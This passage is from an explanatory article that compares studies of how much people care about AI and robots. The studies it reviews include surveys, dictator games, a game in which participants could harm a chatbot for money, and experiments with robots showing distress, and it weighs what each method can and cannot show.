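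The wording of the questions and the choice of sample can change these results considerably. In the representative AIMS sample, 25% said sentient AI is impossible, but in another American survey, which Caviola describes in Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide*, 45% of 1,202 people thought AI could never be conscious. Pauketat and colleagues also gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, who showed less moral concern for AI than the representative sample. Fewer of them (11%) thought sentient AI exists. Since von Schenk and colleagues' experiment and the conjoint experiment both used Prolific, they may understate the public's concern for machines. Their estimates of the descriptions' effects could still be about right, because they compare people from the same source.

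### From a pictured robot to a familiar chatbot

Most of the dictator games used photographs of robots or short descriptions of machines. But 29% of Americans think first of chatbots when they think of AI, and only 8% think first of robots or science fiction, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* reports from the same research that about half of American adults now use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily.

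Telling people that a chatbot they use every day can feel pain would probably affect them less than telling them the same about an unfamiliar robot in a photograph. They have formed a view of the chatbot over hundreds of conversations and may have read its denials that it has feelings, but they have little other information about the robot.

It is also harder to tell what causes what. In the pain experiment, the researchers chose which robots were described as able to feel. Users decide for themselves whether a chatbot can feel, and those who think it can may also be lonelier, like it more or talk to it more often. If they treat it better, any of these differences could be the reason. Treating it kindly may also have led them to believe it can feel.

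A chatbot's behavior can also make it seem to have feelings. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants explained why they had helped or comforted a chatbot. Thirty-eight people in the groups with an emotionally expressive chatbot said that its display of emotion made them feel sympathy. One participant liked that it expressed regret for its mistakes and seemed open to help. But those qualities also make a chatbot seem cooperative, and cooperation increased concern for machines in the conjoint experiment without any mention of feelings. It is therefore harder to isolate the effect of perceived feeling when a chatbot expresses emotion than when participants simply read that it can feel pain.

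Finally, people can insult or delete a familiar chatbot, which they would not think of doing to a photograph. Ladak and colleagues mention a study of the companion chatbot Replika in which users felt guilty about causing its "death" when they deleted the app. This guilt suggests a concern that a dictator game could easily miss, because a user who would hate to delete a chatbot may still see no point in giving it money.

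### Giving something up to spare a machine

The best evidence about real chatbots comes from a game that Caviola developed with Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis. Participants first chatted with an AI that claimed to be conscious and able to suffer. In each of three rounds, they then chose whether to "harm" it for an extra five cents. If they did, the AI described its pain and begged them to stop. Otherwise, it thanked them. The researchers told participants that the AI would simulate suffering and that experts could not rule out that the suffering was real.

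*Moral Concern for AI* reports the game with 498 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-4o model. On average, participants harmed the AI in 1.4 of the three rounds and spared it in the rest, giving up about 8 of a possible 15 cents at five cents a round. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, an earlier version with 394 people from Prolific, participants harmed the AI in 1.8 rounds on average.

Most participants rated the AI's ability to suffer at or near zero before and after the game. Many said that the AI probably could not suffer but that harming it would still be wrong, or that they did not want to be the kind of person who would do it. Caviola concludes that people consider more than whether they would cause suffering. Conversely, *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) points out that people may recognize that an AI is sentient and still give it little consideration, as many do with animals.

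A less obvious explanation is that participants were cautious. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 2% chance that the chatbot can suffer, and would pay $5 to avoid hurting a being that certainly could. Avoiding a 2% chance of hurting it is worth 10 cents to her (0.02 × $5), so she should turn down the five-cent bonus even though she is almost sure that the chatbot feels nothing. Participants certain that it feels nothing would not have this reason to refuse. The researchers could check whether those who rated the AI's ability to suffer at exactly zero were as reluctant as those who rated it slightly higher.

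Participants may also have spared the AI because its pleas were unpleasant to read. To test this, the researchers told another group that they were not talking to a live AI and that someone had written all the replies in advance. These participants would see the same disturbing text if they chose to harm the AI, but Caviola says they were completely willing to do so. Neither the text nor the word "harm" on the button can therefore explain the reluctance in the main version. People seem to have held back only when they felt they were affecting someone, and those in the live version were much more likely to say they had interacted with "someone".

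This comparison fits Anna's caution too, because text written earlier cannot suffer. Participants may also have wanted to look good to the experimenters, since refusing to hurt a live AI looks more admirable than refusing to turn a page. In the game as Caviola describes it, the AI always claimed to suffer, so nobody knows whether people would be as reluctant to harm a responsive AI that denied having feelings.

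Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher at Radboud University, varied whether a physical robot showed distress. Participants could either do a boring task or give the robot a good shake. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task, giving up some of their time. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* reports that people also felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that displayed distress. However, some participants may have wanted only to stop an irritating noise. Testing a robot that made an equally irritating sound with no hint of pain, such as a car alarm, would help separate irritation from pity.

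### Agreement and disagreement with the dictator games

The methods differ in what the researchers varied and in what participants had to give up to show concern.

| Method | What varied | What concern cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game in the pain experiment | Statement about pain | Part of a cash bonus |
| Sacrifice dilemma | Appearance and story | Nothing |
| Conjoint experiment | Eleven traits | Nothing |
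| Descriptions of sentience and autonomy | Statements about each | Nothing |
| Ball game | Exclusion by another player | Nothing |
| Shaking a robot | Sounds of distress | Doing a boring task |
| Harming a chatbot | Live or prewritten replies | Five cents a round |

Most of the experiments that varied a statement, story or display of feeling found effects in the same direction as the pain experiment. People gave more to a machine that could supposedly feel, were less willing to sacrifice it, gave it more moral consideration and avoided shaking it. This agreement is more convincing because the studies have different weaknesses. For example, uncertainty about who receives a robot's money could distort a dictator game but would not affect whether someone shakes a robot.

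Results differ more between methods when people do not believe the machine can feel. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, few participants gave up money for a machine when no person would receive the money. In Dev's thesis, people treated robots no differently from rocks when real money was at stake. But people gave up money to spare a chatbot in about half of the rounds, even though most of them thought it felt nothing.

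The small payment is only part of the explanation. People were more willing to harm the AI when the researchers offered more than five cents, but those who believed the replies were prewritten freely took the five cents. Participants in the harm game had also just talked to the machine and would hear from it again after each choice, while the robots in Dev's experiments with real money were only pictures.

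The stakes for the machine also differ between the two games, because avoiding pain would matter to any machine that could feel it, while money would not. People usually distinguish between refusing a gift and causing harm. If they do the same with machines, dictator games will underestimate their reluctance to harm a chatbot, even if the games accurately measure their willingness to give.
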